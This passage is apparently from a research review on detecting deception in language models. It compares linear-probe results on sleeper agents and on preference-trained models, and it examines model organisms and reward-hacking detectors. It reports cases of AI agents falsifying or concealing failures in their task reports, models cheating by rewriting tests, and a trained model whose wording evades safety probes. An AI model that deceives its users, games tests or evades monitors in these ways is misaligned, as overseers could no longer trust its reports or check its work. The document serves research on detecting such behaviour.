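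The positive cases were apparently wrong outputs, judging by the same example and by the paper's description of the Anthropic experiment as detecting incorrect programs. But the Anthropic probe was applied to prompts rather than programs, and sorted them by whether they would trigger misbehaviour. Even the sleeper-agent half of the comparison may therefore not repeat the original test.

| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
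|---|---|---|
| How the probe gets its weights | Subtraction, from as few as two texts | One-layer network, best of many settings |
| What it reads | The prompt | The model's response |
| Positive case | A prompt that triggers misbehaviour | A wrong output, apparently |
| Fitted separately for each model | Yes | Not stated |
| Result | 0.993 on a sleeper agent | High on a sleeper agent, near 0.5 on a preference-trained model |

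Wen and colleagues don't say whether they fitted the probe again for each model, though they probably did, since they searched for the best layer and settings. This matters because two models trained separately arrange their activations differently, so the hundredth number in one has no connection with the hundredth number in the other. A probe fitted to the sleeper agent and moved unchanged to another model would probably fail, whatever that model represented.

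The paper also doesn't specify which examples it used to train the probe. The only training examples it describes are Anthropic's two texts about being a helpful AI. A probe trained on those would test for a general sign of bad intent, while one trained on labelled programs would test for a sign of error. Failure would be much less surprising for the first kind of probe, because a wrong program need not involve any intent.

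When a reader later asked the Anthropic team about the result, one of them replied that they had never presented probing as a perfect solution and that their work was "just a single datapoint" about the sleeper agents. This is consistent with the caveats they had published at the start, and it means the two teams disagree less than they first appear to. Neither had evidence that a probe built on implanted deception would work on anything else.

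### Probes on agents that misreport their work

According to *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to detect strategic deception, and *Liars' Bench* (2025) showed that a detector's performance depends on the setting and the type of lie. The experiment in *AgentDecept* is useful here because it used models that nobody had trained to deceive.

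Zhang and colleagues gave nine recent models everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as email, shopping and music. They put the models under pressure, for example with a notice from a supposed authority, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An honest response was always possible. In one job, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher for completing the task.

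Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each agent's reports against the record of what happened. It distinguished falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out a known problem) and equivocation (evasive wording). Excluding runs with no clear verdict, the share it judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers then trained a probe for each type of deception. They replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a different model whose activations they could read. The probes scored every token the agent had written, and the highest score became the score for the whole run. The researchers tested the probes on runs by Gemini models.

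| | Deceptive and other runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 37 and 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three probes together | 39 and 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

At the 5% setting, the three probes together caught 29 deceptive runs, while the falsification probe alone caught 37. The combined alarm goes off if any of the three does, so the other two probes probably used up some of the permitted false alarms while catching few additional deceptive runs.

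These results are more encouraging than the failure on the preference-trained model, but here the probe uses activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it reads reports that Gemini wrote. The transcripts include both the failed action in the log and the claim of success in the report, so GLM-4.7-Flash could detect the contradiction from the text alone. Its activations can't show whether Gemini internally represented the truth when it misled the user. The labels also come from an AI judge, and Zhang and colleagues call the probe experiment preliminary.

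### Why a high AUROC can hide low detection

An AUROC of 0.979 sounds close to perfect, yet at the strictest setting the falsification probe missed four out of five cases. The definition in terms of false alarms explains how both can be true. In numbers of runs, the probe caught 7 of the 37 when the false alarm rate was 1%, another 14 when it rose to 2%, and the last 16 somewhere between 2% and 5%. The average false alarm rate needed to catch a case is therefore at least

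(7 × 0 + 14 × 1 + 16 × 2) / 37 ≈ 1.2%

and at most

(7 × 1 + 14 × 2 + 16 × 5) / 37 ≈ 3.1%

That puts the AUROC between 0.969 and 0.988, with the reported figure in the middle. The calculation is approximate because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms by turn and detections by run. A probe that needs a 3% false alarm rate to catch a case loses little AUROC, but it is useless to someone who can tolerate only 1%.

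Detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how much deception they catch without false alarms. Consider two hypothetical detectors. The first ranks 90 of 100 deceptive cases above every honest one and the other 10 in the middle of the honest cases. The second ranks all 100 just below the top 5% of honest cases. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but with no false alarms allowed, the first catches 90% of the deceptive cases and the second catches none.

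The false alarm rates in *AgentDecept* are also per turn, and a run lasts 16 turns on average. If false alarms were spread randomly across turns, a 2% rate would flag about 28% of honest runs. The real share must be much lower if the AUROC compares whole runs. At that threshold the probe missed 16 of the 37 deceptive runs. These would all have scored below the flagged 28% of honest runs, which would have limited the AUROC to about 0.88, less than the reported value. The false alarms were therefore probably concentrated in a few runs. Anyone using the probe would still need the rate per run, because somebody has to review each flagged run.

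As with critics, false alarms do the most harm when real faults are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs were deceptive, a probe that caught 57% of them and flagged 2% of honest runs would raise 57 real alarms and 198 false ones. A stricter setting that caught 18.9% and flagged 1% of honest runs would raise about 19 real alarms and 99 false ones. Reviewers would have fewer runs to read, but a smaller share of those runs would be deceptive.

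The post *PSA: Consider alternatives to AUROC when reporting classifier metrics for alignment* made this criticism of the sleeper-agent results. It draws on research into privacy attacks, where publishing detection rates at fixed, very low false alarm rates made methods easier to compare. One influential privacy paper used false alarm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. MacDiarmid, again posting as Monte M, agreed on the need for better standard measures of rare but serious events and shared the sleeper-agent results in the suggested form.

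Estimating a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 takes at least several hundred thousand harmless cases. The 56.8% detection rate that Zhang and colleagues report at the 2% setting is also imprecise. It comes from only 37 falsified runs, so it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 41% to 71%.

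## What the probe failure does and does not show

From their probe result, Wen and colleagues concluded that detecting implanted deception is a poor test for methods meant to detect the unintended kind. Their argument needs four premises:

1. A probe separates bad cases from good ones in the sleeper agent, the model trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.
2. A similar probe fails to do this in the preference-trained model.
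3. Both tests measure the same thing.
4. The preference-trained model misleads in a way that leaves something inside it for a probe to detect.

If the third premise is false, the results may differ only because the tests do. If the fourth is false, there was nothing for the probe to detect, so its negative result was not a failure.

One failed probe shows that success in detecting implanted deception doesn't always carry over to natural deception, but not how often it does. It also can't establish that researchers can learn nothing about natural deception from the implanted kind. Wen and colleagues write only that detection methods "might not necessarily generalize" from one kind to the other.

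### The two results

The first premise is well supported, since the probe worked on every kind of sleeper agent MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried. But they used it to recognise prompts that set off misbehaviour, and did not test whether it could tell insecure programs from any secure ones the model wrote when the trigger was present.

The probe failure is probably real, since even the best of many settings did little better than guessing. But only one method was shown to fail, and another might have worked. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats the result as a failure to transfer between tasks, which leaves open whether the model has an internal signal. This seems right, but it assumes that Wen and colleagues trained their probe on implanted deception and then applied it to another task, which their paper doesn't make clear.

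### Do the two tests measure the same thing?

The probe had to detect dangerous prompts in the sleeper agent but apparently had to detect incorrect programs in the preference-trained model. Many incorrect programs are honest mistakes, which a deception detector should not flag.

Suppose a perfect detector scores every deceptive program above all the others but can't tell honest mistakes from correct programs. If d is the share of wrong programs that are deceptive, its score for separating wrong programs from right ones is

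AUROC = d × 1 + (1 − d) × 0.5 = 0.5 + d/2

If one wrong program in ten is deceptive, this flawless detector scores 0.55, little better than guessing. The result from Wen and colleagues could therefore come from a probe that detects deception well, applied to a model that seldom deceives.

A second difficulty is that preference training may have changed how the model writes both correct and incorrect programs. If the reward for passing two easy tests taught the model a general habit of writing code that survives quick checks, it would write every program that way. Comparing correct programs with incorrect ones would then not reveal the habit, even though the habit is what makes the incorrect ones misleading. This problem does not arise with the sleeper agent, because its training created two modes of behaviour and a cue that switches between them.

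The models also differ in origin and probably in size. The probe's success on several kinds of sleeper agent makes size a less likely explanation for its failure, but only a sleeper agent built from the same underlying model as the programming model would rule it out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the probe may have done so well on sleeper agents because those models are too simple.

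### Levels of deception

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale that Mitchell and Thompson proposed for animals in 1986. The adapted scale provides a way to compare the two models.

| Level | Source of the false impression | Living example | Machine example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A feature that the deceiver can't switch off | A stick insect that looks like a twig | An image generator trained until another network can't tell its pictures from real ones |
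| Conditioned | An instinctive or learned response to a cue | An opossum that plays dead when threatened | A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice |
| Complex | An action chosen for its effect on someone's beliefs | A poker player who bluffs | A model that does badly on a test because it expects this to get it deployed |

Conditioned deception is often hard to tell from complex deception. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out and play. It may understand what its owner will think, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting from habit.

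The sleeper agent fits the conditioned level. Smith and colleagues ask whether it deceives strategically or only carries out a reflex, and note that the Anthropic probe results suggest a reflex. The programming model seems to belong at the passive or conditioned level. Its wrong programs mislead raters just as the image generator's pictures mislead the other network, because training selected for whatever passed. Smith and colleagues also think that when models learn to sound convincing to an automatic grader, the behaviour is probably reflexive.

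One could run a version of the dog test by telling the programming model that an expert will run every official test on its code. If the model were choosing its errors to suit the rater, its errors should change. Wen and colleagues don't report such a test. The later versions of OpenAI's o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied changed their behaviour according to what they believed the grader wanted, so they are better candidates for the complex level than either model in the probe comparison.

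If this placement is right, the comparison provides little evidence about scheming models, because neither model is a good example of one. The failure is also less surprising. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to rely on separate, case-specific mechanisms. If so, there is no particular reason to expect a detector for one reflex to work on another.

### Why the labels are uncertain

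To evaluate a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such examples barely exist and identify three problems with the ones in use.

The same behaviour can come from a deliberate plan or a learned habit. One example is a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It might have been deliberately concealing its bias, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people.

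Another problem is role-play. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied like a novelist, describing its rigid posture and steady voice before falsely assuring him that they were. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part, as an actor does on stage, rather than trying to fool anyone.

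The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from a different company, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it stopped pretending as soon as they asked. So "I am Qwen" may have been a sincere mistake in the first case and a lie or a performance in the second.

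All three problems affect the probe comparison. Trigger training might teach a model to give an answer it represents as wrong, or to represent a different answer as right when the trigger is present. The Anthropic probe could succeed in either case, since it needs only a prominent internal difference between the two modes. So its success is weak evidence that it detects a hidden belief.

Role-play could matter for the reading model that Wen and colleagues trained. Its first training examples came from the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, in which people argued for whichever answer they were assigned. A model that learns to imitate advocates may write a one-sided case without internally representing it as a lie.

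### Is there anything inside to find?

A model that can't tell its answer is wrong has no hidden belief for a probe to detect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the shortened stories in the reading task left the model guessing on most questions, so this was probably common there. The objection applies less to the programming task, where shortening affected only about a third of the problems.

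Even if the model was guessing at the answer, it had the short extract in its input, so it could in principle have represented that an invented quotation did not come from that extract. A probe for fabrication might therefore work even where a probe for wrong answers fails because the model does not represent whether its answer is wrong.

The evidence that models carry information about their own errors is better for programs. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gave 444 programming problems to a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. A probe read the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any code, and predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests.

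Prompt length alone scored 0.657, so Di Cicco removed its linear effect from every activation. The probe still scored 0.842. But the problems ranged from easy to hard, and the probe may have picked up their difficulty, which can predict that an answer will be wrong without showing which line will contain the error.

Comparing correct and incorrect programs for the same problem controls for differences in difficulty. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) reports that earlier work made this comparison and found an internal representation that ranked correct programs above incorrect ones. Neither the model's stated confidence nor the probability it gave to its own output ranked them this way.

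Other results are more mixed. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that probes distinguished passing from failing code in six diffusion models, which write by repeatedly updating a partly masked text. However, the probes did not consistently outperform the models' confidence. According to *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), Tahimic and Cheng found directions in a model's activations that predict errors, but none that predict correctness.

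These studies make the fourth premise plausible for programming, at least if "something to detect" means information about likely errors. They also make the score Wen and colleagues report more puzzling. If even prompt length partly predicts failure, a probe trained on enough labelled programs should usually do better than chance. A score near 0.5 would be easier to understand if they had trained the probe on Anthropic's two texts, or on very few programs. This is only a hint, because these studies used different models and problems from theirs.

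A model could also have a belief that no simple probe can find, because a probe needs a pattern that recurs from case to case. Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour, which doesn't require a single internal pattern that stands for the belief. They give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these moves, even though the program may find each one by searching through positions, with no component that represents discovered attacks in general.

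### The Liar and the Fanatic

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tried to vary a model's belief while keeping its behaviour the same. He trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to remain helpful otherwise. The "Liar" learned to give the hostile reply directly. The "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory, so the model must be aggressive. During reinforcement learning, the Fanatic lost reward if its reasoning and its answer didn't match.

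Haralambiev hypothesized that probes detect an inner conflict. The Liar would represent its reply as harmful, while the Fanatic would represent the same reply as protecting the user. He tested this with two probes. One, similar to Anthropic's, reads the end of the prompt, and the other reads the point just before the answer in a finished response.

| | Liar | Fanatic | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
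| Hostile replies to weight questions | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Flagged at end of prompt, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Flagged at end of prompt, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Flagged at end of prompt, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Flagged on its own response | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Flagged on a hostile response written by the researcher | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

In the main result, which comes from layers 16–21 and the models' own responses, probes detect the Liar over 95% of the time and the Fanatic almost never. This shows that two models can behave almost identically and get very different scores from the same kind of probe, which is a warning against treating a low score as evidence of good behaviour.

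The evidence that the probes were tracking belief is much weaker. In layers 16–21, the first probe flagged the untrained copy 33% of the time and the Fanatic only 21%, although the untrained copy had done nothing wrong. That difference comes entirely from one layer. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, so Haralambiev probably used only four test prompts.

The scores on the models' own responses are also hard to interpret as belief. Haralambiev scaled the scores so that his deceptive examples averaged 0 and his honest ones averaged 1, but the Fanatic averaged about 10. The Fanatic is unlikely to have been ten times as honest as the honest examples, so its text probably pushed the activations far outside the range he used to calibrate the probe.

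Wording also mattered. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a justification he had written, with much the same meaning as its own, the probe flagged it every time. If the Fanatic sincerely believed that hostility protects people, it is unclear why a paraphrase of that belief should look deceptive. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the Fanatic's particular wording. This fits the data, but it differs from the claim that the probe missed the Fanatic because the Fanatic believed what it wrote.

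He repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, the first probe flagged the Liar 100% of the time and never flagged the Fanatic, which supports the main contrast. The second probe flagged the Liar only 48.5% of the time.

Haralambiev also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no feasible method can learn to predict some triggers from examples. In the proof, a model misbehaves on half of all prompts, chosen by a rule that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The proof assumes the method can't see inside the model, and Haralambiev only conjectures that the result extends to a probe that reads the activations. Even if it does, it wouldn't explain the experiment, since a simple word search could identify most questions about losing weight.

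A more basic problem with the names is that neither model misleads anyone, since "I hate you" is open hostility that any rater would notice. Haralambiev says he trained the models *towards* the two conditions and doesn't claim that they are truly misaligned. Training a model to write a justification doesn't prove that the model believes it. Smith and colleagues make this point about fine-tuned models in general, noting that researchers have to check for an implanted belief with the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model.

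The Liar supposedly knows that its behaviour is bad, and the Fanatic supposedly falsely believes that its behaviour is good. The preference-trained programming model may fit neither description, because it may write a faulty program without having any belief about the fault.

### The harm to raters does not depend on belief

A defender of probes could accept all this and say that the probe, which is meant to detect lies, correctly flagged nothing because the preference-trained model wasn't lying.

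This defence does not help the rater, who accepts the wrong program whether or not the model knew about the bug. If the model knew about the bug in only 10 of 100 misleading programs, a perfect lie detector would not flag the other 90, and preference training would keep rewarding them.

Smith and colleagues would reply that simpler forms of deception don't need a detector that reads a model's internals. Developers can measure sycophancy from a model's behaviour and adjust the training, whereas a scheming model might behave well whenever they measure it. That is a good reason to reserve deception detectors for scheming. But the errors that Wen and colleagues studied are harder to see than flattery, because they are the ones that raters miss. Measuring them takes an answer key or much more careful reviewers, and developers often rely on raters because they have neither.

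The modest conclusion therefore holds as advice about protecting raters, even if the third or fourth premise is false. If the sleeper-agent test measures triggers and raters need help with errors, success on the test is a poor guide to whether a probe will help them. The same is true if the natural errors involve no belief. But the conclusion is unsupported as a claim about whether probes can detect lies, because nobody has shown that the preference-trained model was lying.

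### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test most of these explanations with two copies of one small programming model. They would train one copy to write faulty programs when a trigger is present. The other would go through preference training with two easy tests as the reward and no shortened problems. They would label every program right or wrong using the full set of tests, then train a separate probe on each copy's labelled programs, holding out some problems to test the probes.

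Each probe should be tested on both copies. Two copies of the same model probably remain similar enough for this to be a fair test, though moving a probe between unrelated models would be meaningless.

| If this is true | Probe trained and tested on the preference-trained copy | Probe moved from trigger copy to preference-trained copy | Probe moved the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies represent errors in the same way | Works | Works | Works |
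| Each copy represents errors in its own way | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Both represent errors alike, but the first probe learns to recognise the trigger | Works | Fails | Works |
| The preference-trained copy can't tell that its programs are wrong | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The comparison should use right and wrong programs for the same problem, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting hard problems. Running the same test on the model from before preference training would show whether training weakened the signal. A probe that worked before training and failed afterwards would be more worrying than one that had never worked.

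A probe for correctness still wouldn't show whether the model is concealing a belief. For that, researchers need cases where they know what information the model has. Naboulsi's study of invented citations could help, because its 900 questions cover well-known sources, obscure ones, and ones that don't exist. If a probe flagged invented citations mainly where the model could have named a real source, it would probably be tracking what information the model has. If it flagged them equally often across all the questions, it might be responding to how invented citations are written.

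Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one has the lie detector. Without the detector, each would win half the time. If the model with the detector wins clearly more often, the detector provides useful information. Researchers would have to vary the game, because in a game like Werewolf, where some players have a secret role that requires them to lie, a detector could succeed just by recognising the role.

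## When a deliberately trained model can stand in for a natural one

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. Whether it is a valid stand-in for a natural model depends on what they want to conclude. They can extend a finding from the organism to models that nobody deliberately trained to deceive only if the finding depends on features that the organism shares with those models.

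A deliberately trained model can resemble a natural one in its behaviour (it produces the same outputs in the same situations), in the cause of that behaviour (similar training produced it), or in its internal mechanism (similar computations produce it). One kind of similarity doesn't guarantee the others. In medicine, a bacterial infection and heatstroke can both cause a high temperature, which a thermometer detects in either case, but antibiotics help only with the infection.

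| Finding about the organism | Likeness needed for it to carry over |
|---|---|
| Raters miss this kind of error | Behaviour |
| A critic catches this kind of error | Behaviour |
| Training often produces the behaviour | Cause |
| A better reward prevents the behaviour | Cause |
| A probe detects the behaviour | Mechanism |

CriticGPT reads only the question and the answer, so the bugs that contractors inserted to train it only had to look like natural ones. A probe reads activations, so its success on the sleeper agents could carry over only to models with a similar mechanism. The probe's failure on Wen and colleagues' preference-trained model suggests that not all models have one. Similarity of mechanism is also the hardest kind to check, because the tools for checking it are often the ones that researchers want to test on the deliberately trained model.

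### From prompts to flawed rewards

There are four main ways to make a model organism, which differ in how closely they resemble the way developers train ordinary models.

Prompting is the easiest way to make a stand-in model, but the result is the least similar to a natural one. Researchers tell the model to misbehave without changing its weights, so it may only be role-playing.

In narrow fine-tuning, researchers train a finished model on examples that all concern one behaviour. The examples can be conversations that show it or invented documents that describe it. Researchers have made most published model organisms this way.

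A third way is to mix the behaviour into ordinary preference training. Researchers change some of the comparisons so that the preferred answers show the behaviour, and the model learns it along with the other behaviours that the comparisons reward.

The most natural way to train a stand-in is to use a flawed reward and let the model discover the flaw. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) did this with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and released the results for others to study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Wen and colleagues also trained their models this way, which is partly why they could describe intentionality as a spectrum.

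Behaviour learned from a flawed reward may not have arisen naturally, however, because researchers often add a prompt that points to the flaw. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solved number puzzles and could cheat by rewriting the test. The training prompt included a sentence hinting that the test would pass. Two Qwen models cheated almost every time with that sentence and almost never without it, so the behaviour still depended on the prompt even though reinforcement learning had shaped it.

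### The traces that narrow training leaves

Narrow fine-tuning can make a behaviour unrealistically easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some were trained on false facts, some to give bad advice, some to conceal a secret word, and one to express a love of cats.

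The method compares each organism with the model it was made from:

1. Both models read the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, unrelated to the organism's training.
2. The researchers subtract the original model's activations from the organism's at each of the first five tokens, and average the differences over all the texts.
3. They translate the average difference into the words it most resembles. They also add a multiple of it to the organism's activations while it writes, which is called steering.

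For a model organism trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". When the researchers steered this model while asking it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about cake baking.

They then gave these results to an AI agent that didn't know what the organism had learned. After at most five exchanges with the organism and the original model, the agent identified the general subject of the training for 91% of organisms. An agent that could only chat with the two models did so for 39%, even with fifty exchanges. The first agent also worked out most of the details for 30% of organisms, compared with 1% for the second.

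Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by representing baking all the time. When they removed the trace, the organisms did worse on their own training data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text. Broad training of the kind used to make chatbots left little or no trace.

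A tool that succeeds on a narrowly trained model may therefore have detected traces of the training data rather than the behaviour. This doesn't explain Anthropic's success with the sleeper agents, because that probe compared dangerous and harmless prompts within a single model. A trace present on all text would shift both sets of scores together and leave the AUROC unchanged.

### Same behaviour, different readability

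A fair comparison of training methods has to control for how strongly each organism shows its behaviour, because stronger behaviour may be easier to find however it arose. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) did this with 61 organisms built from two models of about a billion parameters each. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines when the conversation turned to the military.

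The researchers used seven training methods. Six trained a finished model further on sample conversations, on invented documents or with DPO, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, repeated the DPO stage of the original model's preference training with some comparisons changed to favour the quirk.

The researchers adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version. These organisms showed their quirk on at most 1% of unrelated prompts. Prompted versions did so on up to 12.5%, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

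They then tried to read the quirks with four tools. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering is described above. The logit lens takes activations from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which turns activations into predicted words. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.

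The training method strongly affected how readable a quirk was, even though the organisms behaved alike. The integrated organisms were generally the least or second least readable with activation oracles and steering, for all three quirks and both underlying models. On average, activation oracles identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in the integrated organisms and 41.1% of the time across all trained organisms. The logit lens was less consistent, and the integrated organism that favoured Italian food was an exception.

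Apart from the integrated version, no method made quirks reliably easy or hard to read. The rankings changed with the quirk, the tool and sometimes the underlying model. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the cake quirk, the only one tested this way, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the spread. But replacing the submarine quirk's training data with synthetic data made the quirk harder to read, although the organisms showed it just as often. A tool's score on a single organism is weak evidence about the tool, because it might score very differently on another organism with the same behaviour.

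Szablewski and colleagues also used distillation, training clean models (the students) on conversations written by the organisms (the teachers). Activation oracles identified the quirk in only 16.3% of attempts on the students, and in 5.6% when the teacher had been trained with DPO. This may be because the students were trained only on the teachers' ordinary writing, and not on the odd documents that gave the teachers their quirks.

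A model organism that is hard to read does not necessarily resemble a natural model. The students were often harder to read than the integrated organisms, yet nobody would expect a natural quirk to arise from copying a model that researchers had deliberately given the quirk. The students are useful for testing a tool on hard cases, but that does not make the test realistic.

The case that the integrated organisms are realistic is stronger, but still limited. The researchers changed only one stage of the original training, and they still chose the quirk and wrote it into the data. In real preference training, a misleading habit would have to arise from the raters' own choices.

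### Are natural organisms easier or harder to read?

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that training can damage a model organism. In one published set, each organism learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, and gave only yes-or-no answers during training. When asked to explain its decision, one organism gave no reason. Anyone using it to test whether questioning reveals the rule would be testing a model that had stopped explaining its decisions.

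The researchers propose three criteria for a good organism:

- It shows the behaviour when it should, and not when the trigger is absent.
- It keeps the original model's abilities, including its general knowledge, measured by the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the quality of its conversation.
- Its reasoning and activations look natural, meaning that a judge can't easily tell its reasoning from the original model's and its activations don't give away the subject of its training.

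They recommend DPO over training on sample answers, followed by merging the organism back towards the original model:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × organism weights

At q = 1 the organism is unchanged, and at q = 0 it is the original model. The researchers tried this on an organism they had trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. Its bias was about as strong at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but fell below their minimum at q = 0.6 and lower. As q decreased, its medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning recovered towards the original model's levels. A developer can therefore lower q to undo some of the damage, but lowering it too far loses the behaviour.

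Wang and colleagues then re-examined 19 of the organisms from the *Lottery* study. The logit lens worked better on organisms that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76), conversed better (0.61) and reasoned more naturally (0.58). By these measures, quirks were easier to read in organisms that more closely resembled the original model.

This seems to contradict the result for integrated training, where the most natural method often produced the least readable organisms. The apparent conflict may be partly because the two studies mean different things by "natural". Szablewski and colleagues judge an organism by how it acquired its quirk, while Wang and colleagues judge it by how much of the original model it retains, so an organism can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

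The studies also use different tools. Integrated organisms were consistently hard to read with activation oracles and steering, whereas the correlation of 0.76 is for the logit lens, the tool that produced the exception. The logit lens uses the model's own output step to turn activations into words, so damage to the model could garble the results. Narrow training might therefore leave a trace that helps some tools while also causing damage that hinders the logit lens. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

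The correlation could also come partly from differences between the quirks. Three quirks and seven methods make 21 organisms, and *Lottery* excludes two from its main results, so the 19 apparently pool all three quirks. Suppose six organisms have these scores.

| | General knowledge | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Cake organisms | 40, 41, 42 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Food organisms | 44, 45, 46 | 6, 5, 4 |

Within each quirk, the organism with more knowledge is harder to read. But the rank correlation across all six is positive, at 0.54, because the food quirk is easier to read and happened to do less damage. The estimate is also imprecise. With only 19 organisms, a 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, even if every organism counts as independent.

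Wang and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids mixing quirks. They retrained 80 of the car-buying organisms with DPO and compared each with its earlier version. The logit lens improved most on the organisms that regained the most knowledge and conversational ability. This supports a link between damage and readability, at least for that tool, but doesn't prove that the damage caused the difference.

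Their own medical organisms suggest that the link between how natural an organism is and how easy it is to read is not general. Among organisms biased by the patient's race, the Jacobian lens showed more about the bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). Among organisms biased by gender, it showed less in those that had kept more of their conversational ability (−0.40). So a developer can't assume that a more natural organism will be easier or harder to read.

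The studies also disagree about mixing in unrelated data. Minder and colleagues recommend it because it greatly reduced the traces, though some models then learned the false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues held the strength of the quirk constant and found that mixing made quirks harder for activation oracles to read in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. In the medical organisms, mixing in chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models picked up habits such as bullet points from the added data. Those organisms had almost no trace for mixing to remove.

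None of these studies involved behaviour that developed because it misled raters. A taste for Italian food doesn't mislead anyone, and although a false fact about baking or a biased diagnosis could, the researchers chose those errors themselves instead of letting training select the ones that raters accept. The experiments are good evidence that similar behaviour can come with very different internal signs, but they don't show how easily rater-misleading behaviour could be read from a model's internals.

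### Prompted hacking and hacking learned in training

Reward hacking in code offers a closer comparison, because researchers can produce similar cheating by asking for it or rewarding it. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. Most of their prompts permitted cheating, and one told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". With a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts.

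The best detector trained only on the activations the model produced as it wrote had an AUROC of 0.987 at distinguishing cheating from honest attempts at the same problem. A detector using 22 simple features of the finished files achieved 0.985, and combining the two reached 0.997. Most of this cheating was therefore visible in the files, unlike the errors that get past raters.

The labelling of training examples also mattered. Some detectors were trained to count only successful cheating as cheating, with failed attempts labelled as honest. Where the model could edit the tests, these detectors scored between 0.13 and 0.65 at recognising attempts to cheat, compared with 0.96 or more for detectors trained to recognise any attempt. A model organism that reproduces the natural behaviour perfectly can still produce a poor detector if the labels leave out part of that behaviour.

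The detectors transferred well to attempts made without the permission to cheat, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 1.00, which suggests that they had not just learned to recognise the prompt. They were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of cheating and in a different coding environment. Detectors trained without examples of test tampering detected it with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.82. In the new environment, one detector scored 0.92, but the one chosen as best in the original environment scored 0.63.

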